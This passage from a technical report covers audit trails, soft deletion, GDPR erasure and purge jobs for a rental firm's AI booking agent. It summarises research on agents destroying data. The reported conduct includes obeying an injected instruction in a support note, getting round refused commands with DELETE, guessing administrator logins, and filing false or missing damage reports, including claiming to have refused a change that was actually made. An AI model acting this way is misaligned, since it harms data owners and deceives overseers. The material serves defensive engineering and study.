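CREATE VIEW public.current_booking_status AS
SELECT DISTINCT ON (booking_id)
       booking_id, status, reason, created_at, login
FROM public.booking_events
ORDER BY booking_id, event_id DESC;
```

The agent then doesn't need the UPDATE privilege on any table. If it cancels 240 bookings by mistake, the earlier confirmations are still in the log. The firm should still make the agent insert events through a function that checks the current status, or the agent could cancel a completed rental. The event log's owner can also edit it unless the operator makes it a ledger or immutable table.

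One Hacker News commenter had worked at an insurance company whose core system stored data this way, with records going back at least to the 1990s. The commenter found it powerful but said joining tables could be annoying, because each query had to select the right version from each table. An agent that writes its own SQL could easily get this wrong. For example, if it counts every cancellation event, it will include bookings that staff have since reopened.

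An event log also makes it harder to write rules that the database enforces. The firm's unique index prevents two confirmed bookings for the same car and day, but an event log keeps old confirmations forever, so the same index would prevent the firm from rebooking a car for that day after a customer cancelled. Another commenter said most teams that try event sourcing end up using it only for their core records and soft deletion for everything else. For a firm that already has a bookings table, a history table provides most of the benefits with much less work.

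### Chaining entries with hashes

Someone with enough access can edit any of these histories, if necessary by changing the database's files on disk. Hashes, which are short values computed from data, make such edits detectable because changing even one character produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that decides which tools an agent may use and records each decision in such a chain. Each entry stores its number in the sequence, the previous entry's hash and its own hash. The service computes an entry's own hash from the previous hash, the number and the entry's contents. A chain for booking 4127 might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

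| Number | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer requests the car | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | requested → confirmed | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | confirmed → cancelled | 7be2 | d905 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to read "requested → denied" to hide that the firm broke a promise. The new contents hash to 1f6d, which doesn't match the stored 7be2. If the forger replaces 7be2 with 1f6d, entry 2 no longer matches entry 3, which still gives 7be2 as the previous hash.

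The forger can also recompute entry 3, and a computer can do this quickly for millions of entries. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends saving the latest hash in separate storage that nobody can overwrite. If the firm has saved d905 there, it can detect a rewritten chain, which will end in a different hash. It can also detect the removal of entry 3, which the chain alone wouldn't show because entries 1 and 2 still match. Entries added after the last saved hash don't have this protection, so the firm should save a new one often.

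SQL Server's ledger tables work in much the same way. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* says that the ledger can't stop an administrator who controls the machine from editing the files, but that verification will detect the change. The operator has to run the verification and keep the saved hashes, which Microsoft calls digests, away from that administrator.

A system can also compute the hashes with a secret key, so that a forger without the key can't produce valid ones. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain in 500 trials, using ten-entry logs and five forms of tampering, and detected the tampering every time. The test was fairly easy, because the forger never had the key and the only deletions removed an entry from the middle of the log, which is much easier to detect than cutting off the end.

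### What to record when an agent makes the change

An audit trail for human users typically records who changed what and when. With an agent, the firm also needs to know who asked for the change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which responsibility is unclear because one agent asks another to delete a file. The book recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorization it used, the time and the outcome.

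For each of the August cancellations, the rental firm would want these details:

| What to record | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | `booking_agent`, with its model and version | Database login and tool server |
| The person it acted for | The manager | Tool server, from the manager's sign-in |
| Old and new value | confirmed → cancelled | Trigger |
| Reason | "Vehicle damaged" | The agent |
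| Time | 14 July, 14:05 | Database clock |
| Statement | The SELECT with no condition on the car | Database |

The statement in the last row shows the mistake, which is that the agent left out the condition on the car. The reason is wrong for all 240 bookings, since none of those cars was damaged, and the old and new values show only what happened. The history table stores the statement with `current_query()`, which returns the text that the client sent. If the client sends values separately from the SQL, as many libraries do, the text contains placeholders, and the tool server has to log the values.

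Some proposed standards don't require enough detail in audit trails. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines AIMS, a draft internet standard for agent authorization. The standard's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. A trail that met only this minimum could show that the rental agent had called `cancel_booking`, but not for which booking.

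The agent needs its own login so that the audit trail shows which changes it made and which staff made. The name of the person it acted for is harder to record reliably. The history table's `acting_for` column takes its value from a setting that the tool server fills in at the start of each transaction. But any PostgreSQL login can change such a setting, so an agent that writes its own SQL could enter someone else's name. If the firm lets its agent write SQL, it should rely on the tool server's own log for the person's name.

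The agent's earlier actions matter too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the system checked and which person it consulted. The database trigger misses most of this because it doesn't run when the agent only reads data. The firm needs the tool server's log to find out, for example, whether the agent looked up the van's number.

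### Why the agent must not write the trail

An agent that writes its own log can leave something out or report a success that never happened. A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the agent wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the agent logged every action.

To illustrate the problem, Zhao invents a law firm whose policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log records that a user confirmed it in the chat window. But the server that issues approvals has a complete log for the period, with no approval for that email, so the email broke the policy even though the agent's log looks fine.

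*Hearsay* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent's harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its requests. A harness may omit, invent or alter entries in its own record. The paper proposes a separate log, outside the harness's control, of every request to the model and every reply. Comparing the two records in both directions reveals what the harness left out and what it made up. But the outside log contains many of the agent's own words, and it can prove only that the agent wrote them.

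The rental firm can similarly compare the tool server's log with the booking history. If the history contains a cancellation that isn't in the log, someone has reached the database by another route, as the agent at PocketOS reached Railway. If the log contains a successful cancellation that isn't in the history, the change never happened.

In other designs, the agent doesn't write the log at all. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding system must save a record of each action to an append-only store before the action can run. According to the paper, this makes the trail complete, but that is true only for actions that go through the system. A record written before the action also can't include its result. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the agent's software signs every entry with a key that the model can't read. An attacker who takes over the model can't forge earlier entries, but the paper's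 guarantee doesn't cover entries made after the takeover.

The rental firm's trigger meets the main requirement because the agent's login has no privileges on `booking_history` and can't add, change or delete entries. As with the copies of deleted rows, PostgreSQL writes each entry in the same transaction as the change, and the firm must still withhold the TRUNCATE privilege.

If PostgreSQL refuses a statement, the history gets no entry, so an agent could try to delete bookings a hundred times without leaving a trace there. PostgreSQL writes refused statements to its server log by default, so the firm should keep that log as well, and copy both the history and the log to another system.

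### Legal duties to keep a trail

The law requires some businesses to keep an audit trail. In the United States, drug makers and other companies that keep electronic records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record, according to eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*. They must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

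The next sentence of the rule applies directly to soft deletion: "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." A drug maker would break this rule if its agent changed a batch of medicine from "approved" to "rejected" and no record of the old status survived, even if the row itself remained. The same section requires, where appropriate, checks that enforce the permitted order of steps, much like the rental firm's table of transitions. FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection* quotes a separate FDA rule for laboratory studies that also requires the reason for a change.

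The audit-trail rule has been in force since 1997, but Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls it one of the least fully implemented in the industry. Many teams log who changed what and when but overlook the requirements that the trail be secure and that changes not obscure earlier information.

The European Union's AI Act is less specific about old values. Its logging duties cover high-risk AI systems, which include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and safety components of some regulated products. The rental firm's booking agent probably isn't a high-risk system. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but they don't have to include old and new values or be kept in an append-only store. The article sets minimum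 log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check something, so the paper argues that logs should also cover delegation and human oversight. The article's wording doesn't settle whether this is required, but a firm that records whom its agent acted for will be better prepared if regulators adopt the paper's reading.

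The Act also requires companies that develop high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on organisations that use these systems. Six months may be too short for a business whose customers can still dispute a bill after that.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

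The six-month minimum applies unless other laws provide otherwise, in particular EU law on personal data. A history with every version of every booking contains a lot of personal data, so a firm can't simply keep it forever.

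## The case for real erasure: personal data and retention limits

If the rental firm never deletes a booking, it keeps a record of who travelled when for as long as the firm exists, which breaks European Union law. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), better known as the GDPR, allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. This principle, called storage limitation, applies even if nobody complains, so the firm has to decide how long it needs each kind of record and delete it on time.

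Article 17 also lets people demand that an organisation erase their data. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board of Europe's data protection authorities, lists six grounds: the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent that allowed its use, the person has validly objected, the organisation used the data unlawfully, another law requires erasure, or an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. If any of these applies, the organisation must erase the data "without undue delay". It has a month to tell the person what it has done, or up to three months if it explains the delay.

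Two of the five exceptions matter most to a rental firm. It can keep data that the law requires it to keep, such as invoices, and data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim, such as photographs of a damaged car. The others cover freedom of expression, public health, and archiving or research. An exception for one record doesn't allow the firm to keep everything else about the customer.

Oren Eini, who had advised against soft deletion in 2009, added a privacy argument ten years later in *Modeling discussions*. He imagined a customer who asks a company to delete her data, is told that it has, and then discovers that "they secretly kept my data". He advised programmers to ask whether the business needs each record and whether the law requires them to keep it or erase it.

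### How authorities treat hidden and archived data

France's data protection authority, CNIL, held in its *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2023-023 of 29 December 2023* (2023) that making an account inactive neither deletes nor anonymises it. The case concerned NS Cards France, which runs the payment service Neosurf. According to CNIL's *Electronic payment*, the company deactivated customers' accounts after ten years but did not delete them, and it had not purged its databases since it started in 2005. CNIL fined the company €90,000 for this and other breaches of the GDPR, including weak password security, so it is unknown how much of the fine was for the retention failure.

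The same decision allows companies to hide some data instead of deleting it. Once a company no longer needs data for its original purpose, it must delete everything except what it still needs for a legal duty or a possible dispute. It can move the remaining data to a separate archive or keep it in the live database behind restrictions, so that only staff who need it for their work can see it. The row-level security in Microsoft's recipe could provide such a restriction. But the company must still sort the data first and delete what it kept when the time limit for that data runs out.

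CNIL (2024) also reprimanded a company that had absorbed another and kept its table of customer logins. Customers could no longer log in, so the company had no reason to keep the table.

In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Most of the authorities rated compliance as average, according to the EDPB. Some organisations thought that letting customers close their accounts satisfied an erasure request, even though the customers' data stayed in internal systems. One organisation applied its longest retention period to all the data it held.

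An inspection under this programme led to a €300,000 fine in July 2026 for Extia, a French firm that recruits technical consultants. Extia received 265 erasure requests in 2024, mostly from job candidates. According to CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* (2026), it ignored or mishandled more than three quarters of them. It left 12 unprocessed and never told 166 people the outcome. Extia replied that it had deleted many candidates' data automatically, but CNIL held that it still had to tell them.

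Keeping old data also makes a leak more damaging. In October 2024, an attacker reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts at the French telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile. CNIL's *Data breach* (2026) reports that Free Mobile had kept millions of pieces of subscriber data for too long without justification. Most of its €27 million fine probably reflects its poor security, but an attacker can't steal data that a company has already deleted. Similarly, an agent with the SELECT privilege can reveal any cancelled booking that is still in a table it can read.

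### Removing the customer and keeping the booking

The firm rarely needs to know who rented a car three years ago, but it may want to know how often the car was out. It can keep the car's usage history without keeping the renters' identities. For example, when SuperOffice's customer relationship management software permanently deletes a person, it deletes their email addresses and phone numbers. It keeps past meetings, because "a meeting still happened", but sets each meeting's reference to the person to zero.

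The rental firm could do the same by emptying `customer_id` in old bookings and deleting the customer's row. It would first have to allow empty values in that column. It would also have to replace the text in `status_reason`, where an agent may have written that a customer cancelled because of surgery.

This works only if the database's design allows it. When CNIL examined a customer database at the retailer Carrefour, the company said it couldn't erase an email address because the database used email addresses to look up customers. According to the National Law Review, CNIL found that Carrefour had to organise its database so that it could comply. The rental firm avoids this problem by identifying customers with meaningless numbers.

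Removing the customer number from a booking may not make it anonymous. Under EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is safely anonymous if no one could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. If any of these is possible, the data needs further analysis. The firm's old confirmation emails contain each booking number next to a name, so anyone with access to both the emails and the bookings could identify the customer. It is safer to save monthly totals for each car and delete the individual bookings. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the guidelines were a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026, so details may change.

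Masking part of the data or replacing names with codes is not erasure, but several authorities in the 2025 investigation found organisations that had done only that. Making an anonymous copy doesn't satisfy storage limitation either if the firm keeps the original.

### Holding records back for a dispute

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that a firm may need in a dispute. If a customer contests a bill for a scratched door, the firm marks her booking as held, and the purge skips it. Only staff should be able to set or remove the mark. Otherwise, the agent could unmark a booking and lose the firm's evidence, or mark every booking and prevent all deletion. Each hold also needs a review date so that staff can remove it once the dispute ends.

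A legal duty to keep some records has a similar effect. In a 2019 French case, described in the EDPB's *Summary Final Decision Art 60*, a man asked a company to delete his account. The company replied that it had to keep some of his data and told him the date it would delete all of it. The authority found no violation.

An organisation without such a duty has a much weaker case for keeping the data. According to the EDPB, the Maltese authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy. The rental firm's denied requests are much like that quotation. The firm has good reason to keep them for a while, but probably not for years.

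### Destroying the key

The firm can also encrypt each customer's details with a separate key. It stores customer 88's name and address only in encrypted form and keeps her key in another system. When staff look her up, the software fetches the key and decrypts the details. To erase them, the firm destroys the key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in history tables and old backups.

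Encrypting personal data and later destroying the key suits append-only stores, where nobody can remove an entry. In a hash chain, blanking out a name would look like tampering, but if the chain contains only the encrypted name, destroying the key makes the name unreadable without changing the hashes.

The method works only if no copy of the key survives, so the firm has to delete backups of its keys soon after it destroys the originals. It also doesn't erase details stored unencrypted elsewhere, such as the reason for a cancellation or the text of a statement in the history table. An agent that destroyed the wrong key would do more lasting damage than one that deleted a row, because no backup of the bookings can restore the customer's details without the key. Agents must therefore have no access to the operation.

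It is less clear whether the law accepts key destruction as erasure. According to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*, the board's 2025 draft on blockchains, which are a kind of append-only store, required organisations to be able to make the data anonymous when someone requests erasure. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final version for giving too little guidance on when encryption makes data anonymous. The draft guidelines on anonymisation add that identifying someone typically becomes more likely as technology improves. The rental firm should therefore delete what it can and use key destruction for the copies it can't reach.

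### What remains in history tables and backups

| Method | In history tables | In backups |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the customer from a booking | Earlier versions that identify her, until the firm deletes them | Complete copies, until the backups expire |
| Deleting the whole booking | Copies that the triggers saved, until the firm deletes them | Complete copies, until the backups expire |
| Legal hold | Everything, on purpose | Copies that expire on schedule, so the firm must keep the live record |
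| Destroying the key | Encrypted details that nobody can read, and any unencrypted text | The same, unless a backup contains the key |

Half of the authorities in the 2025 investigation raised concerns about backups. Many organisations left backups out when they handled erasure requests, without giving a reason. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may be unwise, since its value depends on staying intact. In that case, it says, an organisation should keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores. It has yet to explain what "without undue delay" means for backups.

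The rental firm should therefore give its backups an expiry date and keep a list of the bookings it has erased. It has to store a copy of that list outside the database. Otherwise, restoring last month's backup would also restore last month's list, which lacks the latest erasures.

Suppliers may hold copies too, including the company that hosts the agent's model or its tool server. CNIL fined one supplier, Mobius Solutions, €1 million in a case that began when data on users of the music service Deezer appeared on the dark web. The supplier's violations included failing to delete its client's data, according to EDPB's *Data breach*.

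### The purge as a separate job

A purge is the scheduled hard deletion of soft-deleted rows. When someone deletes a contact in SuperOffice, the software records the date and moves the contact to a recycle bin. A background process periodically and permanently deletes contacts that have been there longer than the retention time. The retention time is 14 days by default, and an administrator can change it. Khoros, which makes online community software, keeps deleted member accounts for 10 days before purging them. Its *GDPR “soft-delete” period for Aurora* describes the wait as protection against accidental or malicious deletions.

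For the rental firm, an administrator can create a login for the purge and a list of what it has removed:

```sql
ALTER TABLE public.bookings
  ADD COLUMN legal_hold boolean NOT NULL DEFAULT false;

CREATE TABLE public.purge_log (
  booking_id  bigint NOT NULL,
  purged_at   timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now()
);

CREATE ROLE purge_job LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT, DELETE
   ON public.bookings, public.booking_history, public.deleted_record
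   TO purge_job;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON public.purge_log TO purge_job;
```

A scheduler then runs this every night under the new login:

```sql
BEGIN;

WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM public.bookings
  WHERE status IN ('denied', 'cancelled')
    AND status_changed_at < now() - interval '180 days'
    AND return_date < current_date - 180
    AND NOT legal_hold
  RETURNING id
)
INSERT INTO public.purge_log (booking_id)
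SELECT id FROM gone;

-- remove the copies, including those the triggers have just made
DELETE FROM public.deleted_record
WHERE table_name = 'bookings'
  AND object_id IN (SELECT booking_id FROM public.purge_log);

DELETE FROM public.booking_history
WHERE booking_id IN (SELECT booking_id FROM public.purge_log);

COMMIT;
```

The last two statements are easy to forget. The triggers that protect the firm from its agent also run when the purge deletes a booking, and they save new copies of the data the firm is trying to erase. If staff are reopening a booking when the purge tries to delete it, PostgreSQL waits for their change, then deletes the row only if it still meets the conditions.

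The 180 days are only an example. The firm has to choose a period it can justify, and it needs separate rules for completed rentals, extras such as child seats, and customers who have no bookings left. It also has to consider copies of the database. One of SuperOffice's two ways of copying changes to another database leaves the final deletion to the receiving database.

The agent must not be able to log in as `purge_job`, start the job or change its settings. If it could shorten the waiting time to zero, the next run would delete every old cancellation that staff might still want to reopen. The agent can record an erasure request, but for the same reason, a staff member should check who is asking and whether an exception applies.

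### When a wrong status starts the clock

The purge can turn an agent's mistake into a hard deletion, even if the agent has no DELETE privilege and the purge job works as intended. Suppose that in January the agent cancels the wrong booking, one for a rental in August. If the purge waits 14 days, it deletes the booking and its history before the middle of February. When the customer arrives in August, the clerk finds no record of the booking.

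The first safeguard is to delay erasure until people have had time to notice a mistake. Railway's 48 hours would be too short for a booking, so the job above counts from the return date as well as from the status change. The firm should also email the customer whenever the agent cancels a booking, because she is the person most likely to notice the error.

An erasure request can't wait until 180 days after the return date, since the firm normally has to answer within a month. But the firm can leave a short gap between hiding the data and destroying it. The EDPB describes one organisation's tool as "interesting". The tool moves a person's data out of employees' reach and erases it permanently a month later. A wait of 10 or 14 days would leave time to catch a mix-up between two customers with the same name.

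The retention period must not restart too easily either. Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties issued ruling* describes an €80,000 fine against the marketing company Caloga for several breaches, including resetting the retention period whenever someone opened an email. The rental firm would make a similar mistake if it counted from a general "last updated" column, because each small correction by the agent would postpone deletion.

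The second safeguard is a review. The firm can have staff approve bookings for deletion by adding them to a table that the agent can't change, and the job can skip any booking that isn't in it. Reviewers who see a long list of single bookings will probably approve everything, much as users of coding agents approve most permission prompts. A summary makes mistakes easier to see:

```sql
SELECT status_changed_by, status_reason,
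       date_trunc('minute', status_changed_at) AS changed,
       count(*) AS bookings
FROM public.bookings
WHERE status IN ('denied', 'cancelled')
GROUP BY 1, 2, 3
ORDER BY bookings DESC;
```

The mistaken August cancellations would appear at the top as a single line showing more than 240 bookings cancelled in the same minute because of a damaged vehicle. A reviewer would know that one van can't have that many bookings in a month.

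The firm also needs an alert for when the agent cancels far more bookings than usual in an hour, so that it has the whole waiting period to fix any mistakes. A second check just before the purge can stop the job if that night's batch is unusually large. The firm should also investigate a long run of empty batches, which may mean that records are being kept past their limit, as happened at NS Cards France, which set a ten-year limit but never deleted anything.

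## Does withholding the delete command reduce data loss?

Some people want agents to change a status instead of deleting rows, while others would let them delete and keep a copy. They disagree about whether refusing DELETE prevents enough damage to justify the extra work. The best evidence so far comes from Kaya and colleagues, who tested what happens when an agent's login lacks permission to use certain destructive commands. Data loss disappeared in databases where agents had mostly used the withheld commands, but hardly changed where they had mostly deleted rows, which they could still do. In the relational databases, the researchers never withheld DELETE itself while allowing updates, so nobody has yet tested the rule in Microsoft's recipe.

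The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. It had two parts, one with scripted mistakes and one with live agents.

### Scripted mistakes

The first part involved no AI model. The researchers wrote 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting every row or overwriting a column, and a script made each one in four relational databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB (an offshoot of MySQL) and SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file. About one row in 50 was protected, and the researchers recorded a loss if any protected row was missing or altered at the end.

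They compared a login with full access to a least-privilege login, which has only the rights its work requires. Following the vendors' documentation, they withheld from the least-privilege login the commands that drop, truncate or restructure a table, but left DELETE and UPDATE in place. This comparison covers only the other three databases because SQLite has no user accounts. With full access, 53 combinations of mistake and database caused permanent loss.

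| Kind of mistake | Losses with full access | Stopped by least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 |
| Overwriting many rows | 6 | 0 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 |
| Other | 14 | 5 |

These results follow almost directly from the settings, because the login could still delete rows. If the researchers had withheld DELETE too, the databases should have rejected the other nine mass deletions, but the six mass updates would still have succeeded.

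The researchers also tried a filter that rejects suspicious patterns, such as an UPDATE with no condition. It stopped all six mass updates and 38 of the 53 losses overall, more than least privilege did. But the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes it was tested on in the same week, and a command designed to evade the filter got through on all three databases. Neither safeguard stopped the script from running a cleanup meant for test data on production data. Ji and colleagues often saw this kind of error in coding agents.

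When the database refuses a delete command, a script stops, but an agent reads the error message and decides what to do next. The effect of the refusal therefore depends on the agent as well as the database.

### Live agents on nine databases

For the second part, Kaya and colleagues built a fictional online shop in nine databases and had six small open-weight models, which anyone can download, work on it. They ran all the models on a single laptop. In each of the 9,468 trials, the agent had 15 turns to finish and could run statements, list the shop's tables and write a final report. A program then compared the data before and after, so the agent's account did not affect the score.

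Most of the tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't point out. In one, the disk was nearly full and the agent had to free space. In another, it had to summarise recent support notes, one of which told AI assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. Other tasks were to clean up test data, raise the totals on orders from Turkish customers, and repair a nightly report that failed because five orders had negative totals. Four control tasks were ordinary reads and small changes.

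The main comparison used 12 tasks, each in three wordings. Four of the models attempted every wording three times, which makes 432 trials for each database and type of login.

One task resembled Lemkin's code freeze on Replit. The prompt announced a freeze and asked only for the number of cancelled orders, and no agent changed anything in 612 trials. But counting orders gives an agent no reason to write to the database, whereas the Replit agent was building an application.

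### Original rows and backup copies

With least privilege, the share of trials with permanent loss, the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, fell from 13.7% to 5.1% on PostgreSQL and from 15.3% to 6.9% on MySQL. However, this measure also counted rows in a backup copy of the orders table, which the shop kept next to the original. In 215 of the 392 full-access trials with permanent loss, the only protected rows the agent destroyed were in the copy. In 154 of those, the agent was following its prompt, which listed the tables that the application used, left out the backup, and asked the agent to remove everything else.

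Losing a backup is serious, but the shop still has all its orders. The researchers therefore did a second count of only the trials that lost original rows. The table leaves out SQLite, which has no user accounts to restrict.

| Database | What least privilege still allowed | Trials with loss, full access | Trials with loss, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Deleting and updating rows | 4.9% | 4.9% |
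| MySQL | Deleting and updating rows | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| ClickHouse | Deleting and updating rows | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| OpenSearch | Deleting and updating documents | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| MongoDB | Deleting and updating documents | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Cassandra | Deleting and updating rows, emptying tables | 0% | 0.2% |
| Valkey | Deleting and changing individual entries | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | Adding messages | 3.2% | 0% |

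The two zeros at the bottom come from databases that work differently from a bookings table. Valkey stores values under keys, and nearly all its losses came from two commands that wipe a whole database or a whole server. Once the agents could no longer run those commands, the number of trials with loss fell from 48 to zero, even though they could still delete individual entries. The initial count of 48 was high partly because the test put production data in the database where every connection starts. In 23 trials, an agent that meant to wipe the test data wiped production because it hadn't switched databases first.

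Kafka stores streams of messages called topics. It is the only database in the study where the restricted login could delete neither single records nor whole topics, so it comes closest to a test of a ban on deletion. Agents lost original records in 14 trials with full access and in none with the restricted login. In 12 of the 14, they had used the withheld commands. In the other two, they had replaced a record by adding a newer one with the same key. The restricted login still allowed this, so the absence of losses is partly luck. Agents also completed only about 8% of the control tasks in Kafka with full access, so they may have done little damage under the ban because they could barely use Kafka at all.

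On PostgreSQL, agents lost original rows in 21 trials with full access and in 21 with least privilege. The least-privilege losses came from the instruction hidden in the support note in 11 trials and from the task about disk space in 10. On the four SQL databases where most agents could work well (PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse), agents that read the note obeyed its instruction in 35% to 48% of trials.

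The study's best argument for banning DELETE comes from the hidden instruction. The agents obeyed it on PostgreSQL by sending DELETE statements, and PostgreSQL would have rejected all of them if the login had lacked the DELETE privilege. Those statements caused about half the remaining losses, though what the agents would have tried next is unknown.

A secondary run of 2,916 trials on three more databases gave similar results. MariaDB behaved like MySQL, losing original rows in 8.3% of trials under full access and 9.0% under least privilege. In Redis, from which Valkey descends, the loss rate fell from 12.5% under full access to 0.2% under least privilege.

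Least privilege interfered little with the agents' ordinary work. Success on the control tasks fell by at most nine percentage points, and on PostgreSQL it didn't fall at all. A ban on DELETE would have interfered more, because one of the four control tasks was to delete particular rows.

### What agents did after a refusal

In the disk-space task, the restricted login could not drop or truncate a table. In 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the database refused one of those commands and the agent then removed rows from the same table with DELETE, which does much the same thing. After a refusal, agents also sometimes tried to guess an administrator's login or tried one they found in the data.

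A ban on DELETE may not prevent data loss by itself, mainly because an agent that can still update any column might blank out the columns instead. This would be harder to notice than an emptied table, because a table with thousands of blank fields still has the right number of rows. Nobody knows how often agents would do this, because in the relational databases, agents with the UPDATE privilege always had DELETE as well.

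Some agents soft-deleted records even when they could have deleted them. On OpenSearch, a search engine that stores documents, the model Gemma-4-12B obeyed the hidden instruction in eight trials by marking the cancelled orders as deleted with a bulk update. It could have deleted the orders even with the restricted login. The researchers' scoring program counted these trials as losses because the updates altered protected records. Under least privilege, all five OpenSearch losses from the hidden instruction were soft deletions of this kind.

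Soft deletion gave only limited protection against malicious instructions in these trials. The agent removed the cancelled orders from the shop's working data, as whoever planted the note wanted, without using a delete command. The documents survived, which makes repair much easier, but only if someone notices the change and the original values are stored somewhere.

The scoring program computed a fingerprint from each protected record's original fields, so it ignored a newly added marker but counted a change to any existing field as a loss. If an agent changed a protected booking's status from "confirmed" to "cancelled", the program would count the booking as lost. This standard makes sense for finding unwanted changes, but a test of soft deletion would need a different one.

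### Backups and automatic snapshots

The recovery results support letting an agent delete data while keeping a copy elsewhere. In the scripted part, there were 68 permanent losses across the four databases under full access with no backup. Kaya and colleagues then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each vendor documents (for PostgreSQL, the setup for point-in-time recovery). They recovered the protected rows every time, including those that mass updates had overwritten.

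The test was easy because the researchers made the backup just before the mistakes, restored it within ten minutes, and had no legitimate changes since the backup to preserve. The result confirms only that the vendors' instructions work. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so operators of those databases should check the list of accounts separately.

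The clearest result with live agents came from Cassandra, where agents with full access destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, including rows in the backup table. All of these rows could be recovered from the snapshots Cassandra takes by default. Least privilege would have been less effective at preventing this damage, because Cassandra has a single permission for inserting, updating, deleting and truncating. ClickHouse, an analytics database, keeps dropped tables for eight minutes by default, and restoring them within seconds cut the number of trials with permanent loss from 68 to 17.

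Neither default protects against changes to individual rows. The one permanent loss on Cassandra came from an UPDATE, which triggers no snapshot, and ClickHouse has no command to restore deleted rows. A rental firm's agent is more likely to cancel the wrong booking than to drop the bookings table, and the firm would need a history table or the soft-deleted row to restore that booking.

### Damage that agents did not report

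A firm can repair damage only if it knows about it. Of 739 trials in which an agent caused damage of any kind, 123 ended with no report, nearly always because the agent had used up its 15 turns. The scoring program flagged 49 of the other 616 reports for failing to mention the change or denying it. The researchers read all 49 and found that 23 were accurate. Adding the 26 inaccurate reports to the 123 missing ones gives 149 trials, about a fifth, with no usable account of the damage. The true figure may be higher, because nobody reread the reports that the program had passed.

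The researchers chose the turn limit, and a higher one would have produced more reports. But real sessions also end early when a program crashes or a budget runs out.

Other work shows that larger models also give unreliable reports. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now measures false claims of completion in its models and has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the faults it found in GPT-5.6's coding work.

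*Incident-Arena* (2026) describes how an agent can make a false report even after checking its work. In 17 runs, an outside program reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of them, the agent reported that the fault was resolved after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. These runs were designed to check the benchmark's scoring, so they don't measure how often agents make this mistake in ordinary use.

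*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports a more worrying case. Models from one family made a change that needed a review board's approval, but wrote that they had refused to make it. Anyone reading only the transcripts would have judged those runs safe. Only a comparison of the database before and after revealed the change.

A soft-deleted row remains in the table whatever the agent reports, but staff have to know where to look for it. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare database states instead of relying on the agent's report. A firm with a history table can do this with a query.

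### A dozen tasks and small models

The 432 trials for each database and login repeat only 12 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The three wordings of a task gave much the same result, and in 94% to 96% of cases either all three attempts lost data or none did. When the researchers treated each task as one observation and corrected for testing eight databases, none of the differences in original-row loss was statistically significant, not even Valkey's.

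The count of original rows is also a post-hoc measure, which the researchers devised after seeing their first results. They had a good reason, since the first measure mixed up orders with copies of orders. But the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether least privilege helps on PostgreSQL and MySQL, and researchers who choose a measure after seeing results can often find one that gives an interesting answer. They label the recount clearly and report both measures.

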